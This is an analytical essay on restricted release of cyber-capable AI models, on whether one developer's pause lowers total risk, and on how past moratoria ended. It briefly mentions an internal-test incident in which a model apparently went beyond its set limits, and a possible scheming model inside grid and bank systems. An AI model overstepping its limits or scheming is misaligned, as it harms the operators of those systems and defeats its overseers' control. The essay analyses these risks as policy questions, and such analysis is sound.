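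Repairs are much harder to find in the public record. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws that it has reported, or intends to report, to the software's maintainers. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By 2 November it had reported about 5,080 valid flaws and listed 217 as fixed, or 4%, based on figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). At the average pace of the first seven months, maintainers would need about 13 years to clear the backlog.

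The true record is probably better. The ledger lists far fewer flaws than the partners say they verified, so it must omit most of the work companies do on their own products. *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to help repair 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, which is more than all the fixes in the ledger. The ledger may also be out of date. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that it listed 202 fixes in September, while Anthropic's dashboard reported 421.

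Many of the reported flaws also matter less than Anthropic's counts suggest. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had checked 34 by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

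The speed of repairs now depends on how many people are available to check and fix flaws. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them in bulk, which shifts the work to people who are often volunteers. A large company with its own security staff can use a head start to fix flaws quickly, but a small open-source project may only end up with a longer list of problems.

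Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or most of the flaws may never have been worth exploiting. Both explanations fit the figure, so it is weak evidence for either view of the programme.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model gains time only until someone else offers the same abilities without restrictions. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies used different tests, so this is only a rough measure of the gap between them.

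Later results suggest a shorter one. On a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists scores of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, released in September. But the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so comparing Anthropic's own models is more reliable. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that customers had by early October, scores 67.6% with its safeguards off, so it overtook the restricted Mythos 5.1 within about five weeks.

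Defenders still have a head start, because OpenAI also restricts its models' strongest hacking abilities and Anthropic's safeguards block most hacking work on the public version of Opus 5.5. That head start lasts until the first *unrestricted* model catches up. In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If American developers lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, as Dario Amodei believes, Chinese equivalents would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027, and several Chinese developers publish their models' weights.

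Together these figures suggest a head start of roughly 6 to 14 months from April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's own cheaper models are progressing rapidly, so the shorter half of that range is more likely. The dates for unrestricted models are still forecasts, but early December 2026 already falls within the range. The ledger still lists thousands of flaws as reported and unfixed.

Each new restricted model gives vetted defenders another head start, but only for the abilities it adds. Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3% on the same test, so they still have a better tool than the public. That advantage won't protect a hospital from a flaw that Mythos Preview could find in April and a freely available model can find next spring.

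### What vetting can't stop

Vetting users does little to prevent theft, because a spy who copies a model's weights doesn't need to apply for access. Unauthorised people can also get access to the model without stealing it. Bloomberg reported that some reached Mythos Preview on the day of its launch, partly by using the credentials of a person who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they got beyond the contractor's systems.

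Leaks become more likely as access widens. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such leak in a year would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Account security and monitoring can limit what an intruder does, but a developer that widens access should expect some intruders.

Dangerous insiders are fewer than dangerous outsiders but harder to exclude, because they pass the checks honestly. An approved tester may later be bribed, threatened or dismissed. The developer's own staff may have access to less restricted versions than any customer does, and a customer programme doesn't cover them.

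Vetting users also cannot ensure that the model itself behaves safely. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident happened during internal tests, so restricting who could be a customer could not have prevented it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement instead describes training the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI also tried to make the model more cautious about users' intentions.

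For this kind of risk, restricted access could make an accident worse. The vetted users include companies that run power grids, banks and operating systems, and they get the model with the fewest safeguards. A scheming model would already be working inside some of the systems where it could do the most damage. A developer that relies on restriction therefore needs a separate argument that the model itself is safe to use in those systems.

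### Marketing, fairness and power

Sam Altman called Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". His own company was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small group at about the same time, which weakens his charge but doesn't refute it. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a more specific complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details people would need to check.

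The British government's tests support Anthropic on the danger, finding Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model tested before it. A release can be both good publicity and a sensible precaution. Schneier's complaint about missing details is harder to answer, because most of the figures for the programme's achievements come from Anthropic. However, the company has added thousands of entries to the ledger since Garrity used it to criticise the company.

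Restriction is also unfair to defenders who don't get access. Large technology companies got Mythos Preview first, while Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would need such tools. The best reply is that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including people who never use the model. Anthropic has also let partners share findings with outsiders since May, and individuals can now apply for the lowest tier. These changes reduce the unfairness, but a small company whose custom software no partner maintains still gains little from others' early access.

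The most serious objection is that restriction gives a few people power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it reviews the top tier together with the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" after that government cut off foreign users in June. OpenAI also objected to official control over its customers, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes its view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

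Someone has to choose the users while a model is too dangerous to give to everyone, but it doesn't have to be the company that sells it. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals from rejected applicants and report how often approved users misuse a model. Other countries would still depend on the US government unless the body also had a say over export controls, and the government has little reason to give up its power over them.

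## Does one developer's pause lower the total risk?

People who would stop and people who would continue disagree most about how one careful developer's pause would affect the rest of the industry. Karnofsky thinks less careful companies would take the lead, so the public would gain little. His critics think a developer that pauses removes its own contribution to the danger. Each side can be right about a different kind of danger.

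### Displaced risk and added risk

If only the leading developer's model matters, a leader that pauses shifts the risk to whichever developer overtakes it. A pause does lower the total risk if each developer's model could independently cause a catastrophe, because each model then adds to the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's model has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's model has a 10% risk. A pause for safety work would cut the careful developer's risk to 1%.

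If risk is displaced and the rival leads 30% of the time, with a 5% risk from the careful developer's model and 10% from the rival's, the total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% = 6.5%. A pause might cut the careful developer's risk to 1%, but it also gives the rival a better chance of leading. If that chance rises to 50%, the total falls to 5.5%. If it rises to 80%, the total rises to 8.2%. The pause lowers the total only if the rival's chance of leading stays below about 61%.

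If the risks add, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% without a pause and 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9% with one, regardless of which developer leads. The pause would raise the total risk only if it made the rival reckless enough to push its own risk from 10% to above 13.6%.

The displaced case depends heavily on how careless the rival is. If the rival's risk is 20%, the break-even point falls to 45%. If it is 5%, the same as the developer's before its pause, a pause helps as long as the developer has any chance of still leading. The argument against pausing therefore holds only if the rival is clearly less careful than the developer.

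A developer that doesn't know which case applies can still compare how much a pause would change the total risk in each. If a pause would give the rival an 80% chance of leading, pausing raises the risk by 1.7 percentage points in the displaced case and lowers it by 3.6 in the added case. Pausing therefore lowers the expected risk if there is at least a 32% chance that the risks add.

### Which dangers are which

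Losing control of the first superintelligence is the clearest example of displaced risk, but only if that system determines what happens afterwards. A developer that kept control of it might use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. If the developer couldn't or wouldn't do that, the next developer's system would add to the total risk.

The risks of accidents in training and internal use mostly add up across developers, so one developer's pause lowers the total. The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own tests, so a pause at OpenAI would have prevented it regardless of what Google was doing.

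An attacker needs only one model and will choose the one with the weakest safeguards, so misuse fits neither pattern well. Holding back a model that could help make a pathogen removes the danger while no other developer has one, but achieves almost nothing once a comparable model with weaker safeguards is available. Theft is similar, because a spy who can't get one company's weights may steal another's.

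### What the race models assume

The earliest formal work was on displaced risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Once a team has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect that probability. Teams also feel some enmity *e* towards each other, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

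Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and its payoff is *s* × *e* higher if it wins than if it loses. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*, the extra risk of disaster times its chance of winning anyway. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams take less care when there are more of them (higher *n*) or when they dislike each other more (higher *e*).

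With μ = 1.5 and full enmity, the formulas give a 25% chance of disaster for two teams and 70% for five. For two teams, the risk rises to 50% if each knows its own capability, and to 52% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. Halving the enmity lowers the 52% to 30%.

The model partly supports the relative-risk argument. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks, so if a strong team slows down, a more reckless one may win. All teams choose the same safety level when none knows its own capability, and a team that takes extra care then can't raise the total risk unless its rivals react.

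Later models change who bears the danger and what rivals can see:

| Model | Rivals | What they know | What safety costs | Whose danger counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Nothing, their own capability, or everyone's | A lower chance of winning | The winner's |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Each other's progress, at once or after a delay | Slower growth and a smaller lead | The leader's, at every moment |
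| Gan, on companies | Three in the main case | The research effort they expect from each other | Delay and a lower chance of a commercial prize | Every company's |
| Gan, on countries | A leader and a follower | The follower races whatever the leader does | Some or all of the lead | Both, until the first finishes or until both do |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading model gets further ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome. In between, racing and a shared safe pace are both stable, so a rival might match a pause or exploit it. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses only about 1.5%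 of its expected profits, but this loss is enough to make it race.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden internal models make restraint harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information increases the danger. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' study choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see someone cheat.

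Other models reach different conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it doesn't affect the decision to go first, because each racer suffers the catastrophe whichever of them causes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that self-interest can favour a moratorium if losing control would be much worse than losing the race. An older model, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumes that safety is expensive and slow but that setbacks fall only on the developer that skipped it, which fits an ordinary product failure better than a loss of control over superintelligence.

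### Two estimates of what a pause achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies whose risks add together. When all three race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three companies to the same low level would cut the risk to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. In the model, if the commercial prize is small compared with what each company earns anyway, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

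*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a leading country with a six-month lead that pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety. If the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches AI that surpasses top experts, the pause cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%. If the other country's project stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%. Displacing risk to the other country doesn't make the pause harmful here because the leader resumes just before that country catches up.

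The effect of a pause depends heavily on how the leader uses it. If the leader gives its spare computing power to customers instead of safety research, the 29% rises to 71%. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, a pause lowers the risk from 94% to 47% when both projects run to completion. A developer that pauses should therefore publish as much of its safety work as it can.

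Some slowdowns increase the global risk. A limit on the leader's monthly risk raises it from 80% to 97%, and a requirement to use older models for research, similar to Amodei's waiting period, raises it to 87%. Both make the leader's own project safer, but they slow it most near the end, when the follower can draw close with a model that is also very dangerous. This problem is much smaller when a rule binds both countries than when one acts alone.

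All these percentages come from scenarios with assumed inputs, so the comparisons between them are more useful than the levels.

### How long the leads are

The leading American companies are only months apart, as the gap of roughly five months between Mythos Preview and Astra suggests.

Estimates of the American lead over China are only slightly longer. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Test scores can make the lead look smaller. A Stanford report quoted by Futurism put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, but a gap in scores doesn't translate directly into months. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign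 Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Sources also disagree about whether the US lead over China in AI is shrinking. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis from August that found the lead narrowing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

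America's advantage in computing power is clearer. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research, since more chips will then mean more researchers. But he considers the objection that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. If five American companies shared a nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a pooled Chinese project. The national advantage is therefore a better argument for a national slowdown than for a pause by one company.

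### How much followers depend on leaders

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. A follower that relies on the leader's work will slow down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy.

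Gan gives a formula for this. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, and a share *d* of its progress came from the leader's work, it catches up in −ln(1 − *d*)/*d* times the original lead. For a six-month lead:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Months to catch up after the leader stops |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 50% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |
| 90% | 15.4 |

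Nobody has measured the share. Gan derives a figure of about 80% from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take 12 months, so the figure isn't evidence for that guess. The commentary *America First* says that Kimi K3 is "definitely borrowing something from US models", but also that Chinese laboratories invented techniques that American ones now use.

By a rough calculation from Gan's assumptions, cutting the risk in the invented example from 5% to 1% would take about 19 months of safety research at the ordinary pace, or about nine if the developer moved all the computing power it uses for capabilities work to safety. A developer with a six-month lead would still be ahead after a nine-month pause only if the follower got more than about 58% of its progress from the developer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead.

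All of this assumes that all frontier developers pause. If Anthropic paused alone, Chinese developers could still copy OpenAI and Google, so they would hardly slow down. Anthropic's American rivals could pass it within months.

How much a pause lowers risk also depends on which work it stops. In Lifland's model, delaying the start of a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Such a short delay would give rivals little chance to gain ground, but it would also do little to protect the public.

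### A warning or an opening

Karnofsky expects rivals to exploit a pause, while Westover and Lifland expect it to make coordination easier. Both may be right about different rivals. A start-up looking for investors has more to gain from the leading developer's pause than a government worried about losing control of AI does.

China's strategy gives some reason to doubt that it would speed up much if an American company paused. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about several other AI races, such as the one for efficient models, than about human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" plan, in which China accepts weaker models for about ten years while it builds up its chip industry. A shortage of chips would also limit China if it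 tried to speed up. But China could change its plans if a pause brought the lead within reach.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind. A leader that pauses might therefore also reduce the pressure on its rivals to make such choices. But if they overtook it, it would face the same pressure itself.

### What would settle the matter

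The American crackdown on distillation is a natural test of how much followers depend on leaders. If Chinese progress slows sharply while the supply of chips stays about the same, Chinese developers depend heavily on American ones, and a slowdown by all the American companies would be safer than it looks. Comparing Chinese developers that relied heavily on distillation with those that didn't would help separate the crackdown's effect from that of export controls.

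A rival's first reaction to a pause may reveal little. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races to catch up whether or not it intends to cooperate afterwards. Its behavior after catching up is more informative. If it slows down too, it took the pause as a warning. Observers could also check whether the rival shortened its safety tests or moved computing power from safety to capability research. Either change would suggest that its own risk was rising.

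Outside evaluators could check the developers' claims to be more careful by running the same tests on each of them, with the same access. If the rival proved about as safe as the developer considering a pause, the pause would lower the risk whether risks are displaced or added.

Incident records can show whether accidents and misuse come from followers' models as well as the leader's, but nobody can observe beforehand whether the first superintelligence would end the danger from later ones. A developer that wants to continue because it believes this would happen can at least explain how it would stop the next developer from building a dangerous system. Outsiders can then judge whether the plan would work and whether they would want one company to carry it out.

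## How past moratoria over missing safety evidence ended

In November 2026 Grace wrote that if people stopped AI development, the risk of their "not starting up again for an extremely long time" would be low. Grace argued that people would be unlikely to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. Grace suspects that those who fear a permanent halt trust their own judgement too much and that of later decision-makers too little.

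In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban". He compares restarting development to getting into cold water, which a swimmer who means to go in can keep putting off for another minute. Leaders could keep postponing a restart without ever deciding to ban AI. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, so he worries most about a tightly enforced global agreement, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. He also thinks a halt is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials impose it for technical reasons.

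A halt could also end too soon. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that a rule that stops everyone is easier to design than a way to approve the next step once it is safe enough. An international body that evaluates models might need to see algorithms that countries don't want to share. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make any chips outside the agreement more powerful. Governments might therefore have to decide whether to restart development before agreeing on how to make that decision.

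Seven halts in aviation, biology, nuclear power and farming give some idea of how realistic each fear is.

### A repair that regulators could test

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, two days after China did. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* describes how, in both crashes, a stall-prevention system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to regain control. The FAA lacked evidence that Boeing understood the fault and had fixed it. It would lift the order once it had approved new software and pilot training.

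The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, which Shepardson and Johnson (2020) describe in *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* as the longest grounding in commercial aviation history. The FAA rescinded its order on 18 November 2020, but airlines still had to complete the required repairs and training before they could fly the plane again (FAA, *737 MAX Timeline*, 2022). The agency's head, Steve Dickson, said he had "100 percent confidence" in the plane, *Flying* reported.

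The FAA had certified the original design of the Boeing 737 MAX, so its confidence in the changes might not have reassured many people on its own. But regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil also reviewed the changes, and each made its own decision. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

The grounding ended mainly because of evidence. Engineers could reproduce the fault in a simulator, change the software and check that the fault was gone. Boeing could do most of this work itself, and it had a strong reason to hurry because the grounding cost it roughly $20 billion.

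The evidence was also narrow. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. Tests of MCAS could not have revealed a factory mistake made three years later. Similarly, a developer that fixes the fault behind one AI incident is still far from showing that its model is safe.

### Going ahead under new rules

Biologists called the first of these halts themselves. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that the request covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and any that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could infect people or spread outside the laboratory. The halt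 was to last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. It had no legal force, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed it.

The conference met seven months later at Asilomar in California. The participants still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, so they agreed to match the precautions to the suspected hazard. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, but most could begin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, turned the provisional rules into formal guidelines in mid-1976.

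In the terms Clymer and colleagues use for AI, the biologists couldn't make an inability argument, so they made a control argument. Much of the evidence about the hazards came later, from research the rules allowed. In one experiment, published in 1979, scientists in a high-security laboratory put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria hardly ever infected mice. NIH relaxed its guidelines repeatedly as such results came in.

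The biologists resumed their work before they had the safety evidence, and nothing terrible happened. They may have judged the risk well, or the work may have been so safe that any rules would have been enough.

The second biological halt ended less conclusively than the first. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier for mammals to catch through the air. A series of safety lapses at government laboratories had led it to reconsider the risks and benefits of this research, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The government had no agreed assessment of whether the benefits were worth the risk of starting a pandemic, and scientists' published estimates of that risk differed by several orders of magnitude.

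NIH had said the pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" led to a new government policy, in a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes. The government could meet this condition by completing the policy, even if the disagreement remained unsettled. It did so on 19 December 2017, three years and two months after the pause began, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reported that the new policy required an independent panel to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of each proposal before the government considered funding it. Experts who spoke to CIDRAP for *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the policy, but some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly.

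The pause also affected few studies. It cut off federal money for 21, according to Discover, and NIH later exempted 10 of them.

The debate resumed after the COVID-19 pandemic, which some American officials blamed on a laboratory leak. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a stricter policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing one. The new halt had the same weakness as the old one, since it would end when officials adopted a policy, regardless of what anyone had learned about the risk.

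### Two answers to nuclear waste

Two moratoria on nuclear power in the United States began because nobody had shown where the country would permanently put its spent reactor fuel. One ended after two years, and the other has lasted about half a century.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had long licensed reactors on the assumption that a permanent underground store for spent fuel would exist "when necessary". In June 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the latest version of this assumption. According to the NRC, the court objected that the regulator had not examined what would happen if the store were never built, and had not looked closely enough at the risk of leaks and fires in spent fuel pools.

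In August the regulator stopped issuing new and renewed reactor licences until it had dealt with the ruling. It kept reviewing applications in the meantime, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC suspends final licensing decisions* (2012), so the halt harmed companies less than its length suggests.

The regulator lifted the suspension on 26 August 2014, when it approved a new rule and an environmental study. The study covered leaks, fires and a scenario in which no permanent store ever opens. Because the rule settled the question for every plant, the regulator dismissed 20 of the 22 objections that opponents had filed in individual licence cases.

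WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, complained that the regulator had given up on confidence in a permanent store and accepted storage without one, even for thousands of years. That description is fair, but the test had not quite been lowered, because the court had never required a permanent store. It was applying an environmental law that requires agencies to study the consequences of their decisions, and the regulator did produce the analysis that the court found missing. But anyone who thought the halt was about where the waste would go had no better answer in 2014 than in 2012. Environmental groups asked for another suspension until the regulator made a new safety finding on disposal. The regulator refused in 2015, and the appeals court upheld the new rule the following year.

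Since 1976, California law has barred new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. By contrast, the owner of the Fermi 1 reactor could start building before it had answered the safety questions. The legislature passed the law shortly before voters rejected much harsher limits in a referendum. In 1978 the Energy Commission found that the condition had not been met. Power companies challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 on the grounds that the state was protecting itself against an economic risk and leaving radiation safety to the federal government.

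California's ban on new reactors was still in force in 2025, even though the condition for lifting it is clear and a named body judges whether it has been met. The federal government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for nuclear waste, then dropped the project around 2010 after years of opposition from the state. A company that wants to build a reactor in California can do almost nothing to get the condition met, since only the federal government can approve a disposal method. California could also get its electricity from other sources, so it was under less pressure to reconsider. The law exempted the state's two reactors at Diablo Canyon, which still run.

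Two other states with similar laws ended their halts while the country still had no permanent store for waste from power plants. Wisconsin repealed its condition in 2016, and a year later Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with one for a plan to store the waste safely. Both halts therefore ended because legislators removed or lowered the test.

### Modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law required it to stop. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block approvals, announced that they would do so until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food supply.

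Opponents of the crops said that nobody knew their long-term effects on health and the environment. But labels can't show whether a crop is safe, and the EU's scientific advisers had already given favourable opinions on several of the crops awaiting approval. The governments' formal condition was therefore only loosely connected to the evidence opponents said was missing, and no body was responsible for deciding when there was enough.

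In 2003 the EU adopted the labelling and tracing rules, and the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2004 the European Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn after national governments failed to agree. The WTO ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. The new rules and the threat of trade penalties both favoured ending the halt, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

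The halt hardly ended for European farmers. The EU didn't approve another modified crop for planting until 2010, and the manufacturer stopped selling that crop, a potato for industrial starch, in Europe two years later. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban planting without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half of them have done so. Both fears came partly true, because imports resumed without evidence that satisfied the opponents and planting never properly recovered.

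### What made a halt end

| Halt | Who imposed it | What evidence was missing | What would lift it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Whether altered bacteria could infect people or spread | A conference on hazards, and ways to contain them | 7 months for most work; 2 years to formal guidelines | Agreed precautions |
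| Risky virus research, 2014 | US government | Whether the benefits justified the risk of a pandemic | A new government policy | 3 years 2 months | The policy |
| Risky virus research, 2025 | US president | The same | A stricter policy | Beyond its 120-day deadline | No policy by the deadline |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | FAA and other regulators | That Boeing had found and fixed the fault | Approval of the repair and of pilot training | 20 months in the US | Tests of the repair |
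| US reactor licences, 2012 | NRC, after a court ruling | The effects of leaks, fires and having no permanent store | A new analysis and rule | 2 years | The analysis, which assumed less |
| New reactors in California, 1976 | State legislature | A demonstrated way to dispose of waste | A finding by the state's Energy Commission | At least 49 years | Still in force in 2025 |
| Modified crops in the EU, 1998 | A blocking group of governments | Long-term effects on health and the environment | Labelling and tracing rules | 5 years 7 months | New rules and trade pressure |

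Only the 737 MAX returned to service because tests had answered the original safety question. Reactor licensing resumed after a real analysis, but of a different question from the one most of the public cared about. The other halts that ended did so when people agreed on a procedure for proceeding despite the uncertainty. Such an outcome can be acceptable. The Asilomar precautions were sensible, and having a panel review dangerous virus experiments is better than having no panel.

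Having a defined test and a body to judge it did not reliably shorten a halt. The FAA and the Energy Commission both had them, but the first halt lasted 20 months and the second has lasted for decades. The biologists restarted fastest, although they began with a planned conference and no standard of safety. A clear test did let outsiders see whether regulators had applied it, since anyone could ask the FAA whether the new software had passed. In Europe, nobody could say what result would satisfy the governments that had doubts about safety.

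The length of a halt seems to depend more on whether the people who want it to end can do what is required. Boeing could repair its plane and the nuclear regulator could write its own study, but California's power companies couldn't open a permanent nuclear waste repository in Nevada.

The proposed AI halts look more like California's in this respect. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires broad scientific consensus and strong public support, which no developer can supply alone. MIRI's treaty would also restrict some of the research that might produce the evidence. A halt could avoid this problem if it allowed safety research on existing models and set a test that a developer could pass on its own. However, nobody yet knows how to write such a test for superintelligence.

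A permanent halt, however, is easiest to tolerate when the product has substitutes. California could burn gas and Europe could import soybeans. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, as Amodei hopes, the pressure to restart would be far greater than any the Energy Commission has faced. This supports Grace's view that people wouldn't forget about superintelligence. But it also makes the opposite fear, that a halt would end too soon, more serious, because the same pressure would push governments to accept a review panel or a reporting rule in place of the missing evidence. An early restart on a weaker condition, as in Kentucky, therefore seems more likely than a permanent ban.

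### How far the comparison goes

Seven cases can't establish how often halts become permanent. Of the six that began before 2025, one has lasted more than ten years. Even if those six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of halts that last that long would run from about 0.4% to 64%. The cases are also hand-picked, and starting with Germany's response to the Fukushima accident would make Bostrom's worry seem much more plausible. Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months after the accident in March 2011. That summer its parliament voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last shut down in 2023.

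Most of the halts also depended on a single authority or a small group. One agency controlled whether the 737 MAX could fly in the United States, and one government controlled the federal research money. The biologists of 1974 were a small community whose members depended on one another's good opinion. A global halt on AI would have to bind rival governments and companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. By contrast, a company that pauses its own training, as OpenAI did in 2026, can restart whenever its executives are satisfied.

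Rivals also had less to gain by breaking the moratorium. A laboratory that ignored the Berg letter might have published a few months early and ruined its reputation. There was some commercial temptation, but it was modest. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the halt, and Genentech, the first large biotechnology company based on it, was not founded until 1976.

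The nuclear testing moratorium is a closer match for the rivalry in frontier AI, though it was not mainly about missing safety evidence. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a binding treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later, both without waiting for new evidence about the dangers of fallout.

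## What the law does when acceptable risk cannot be shown

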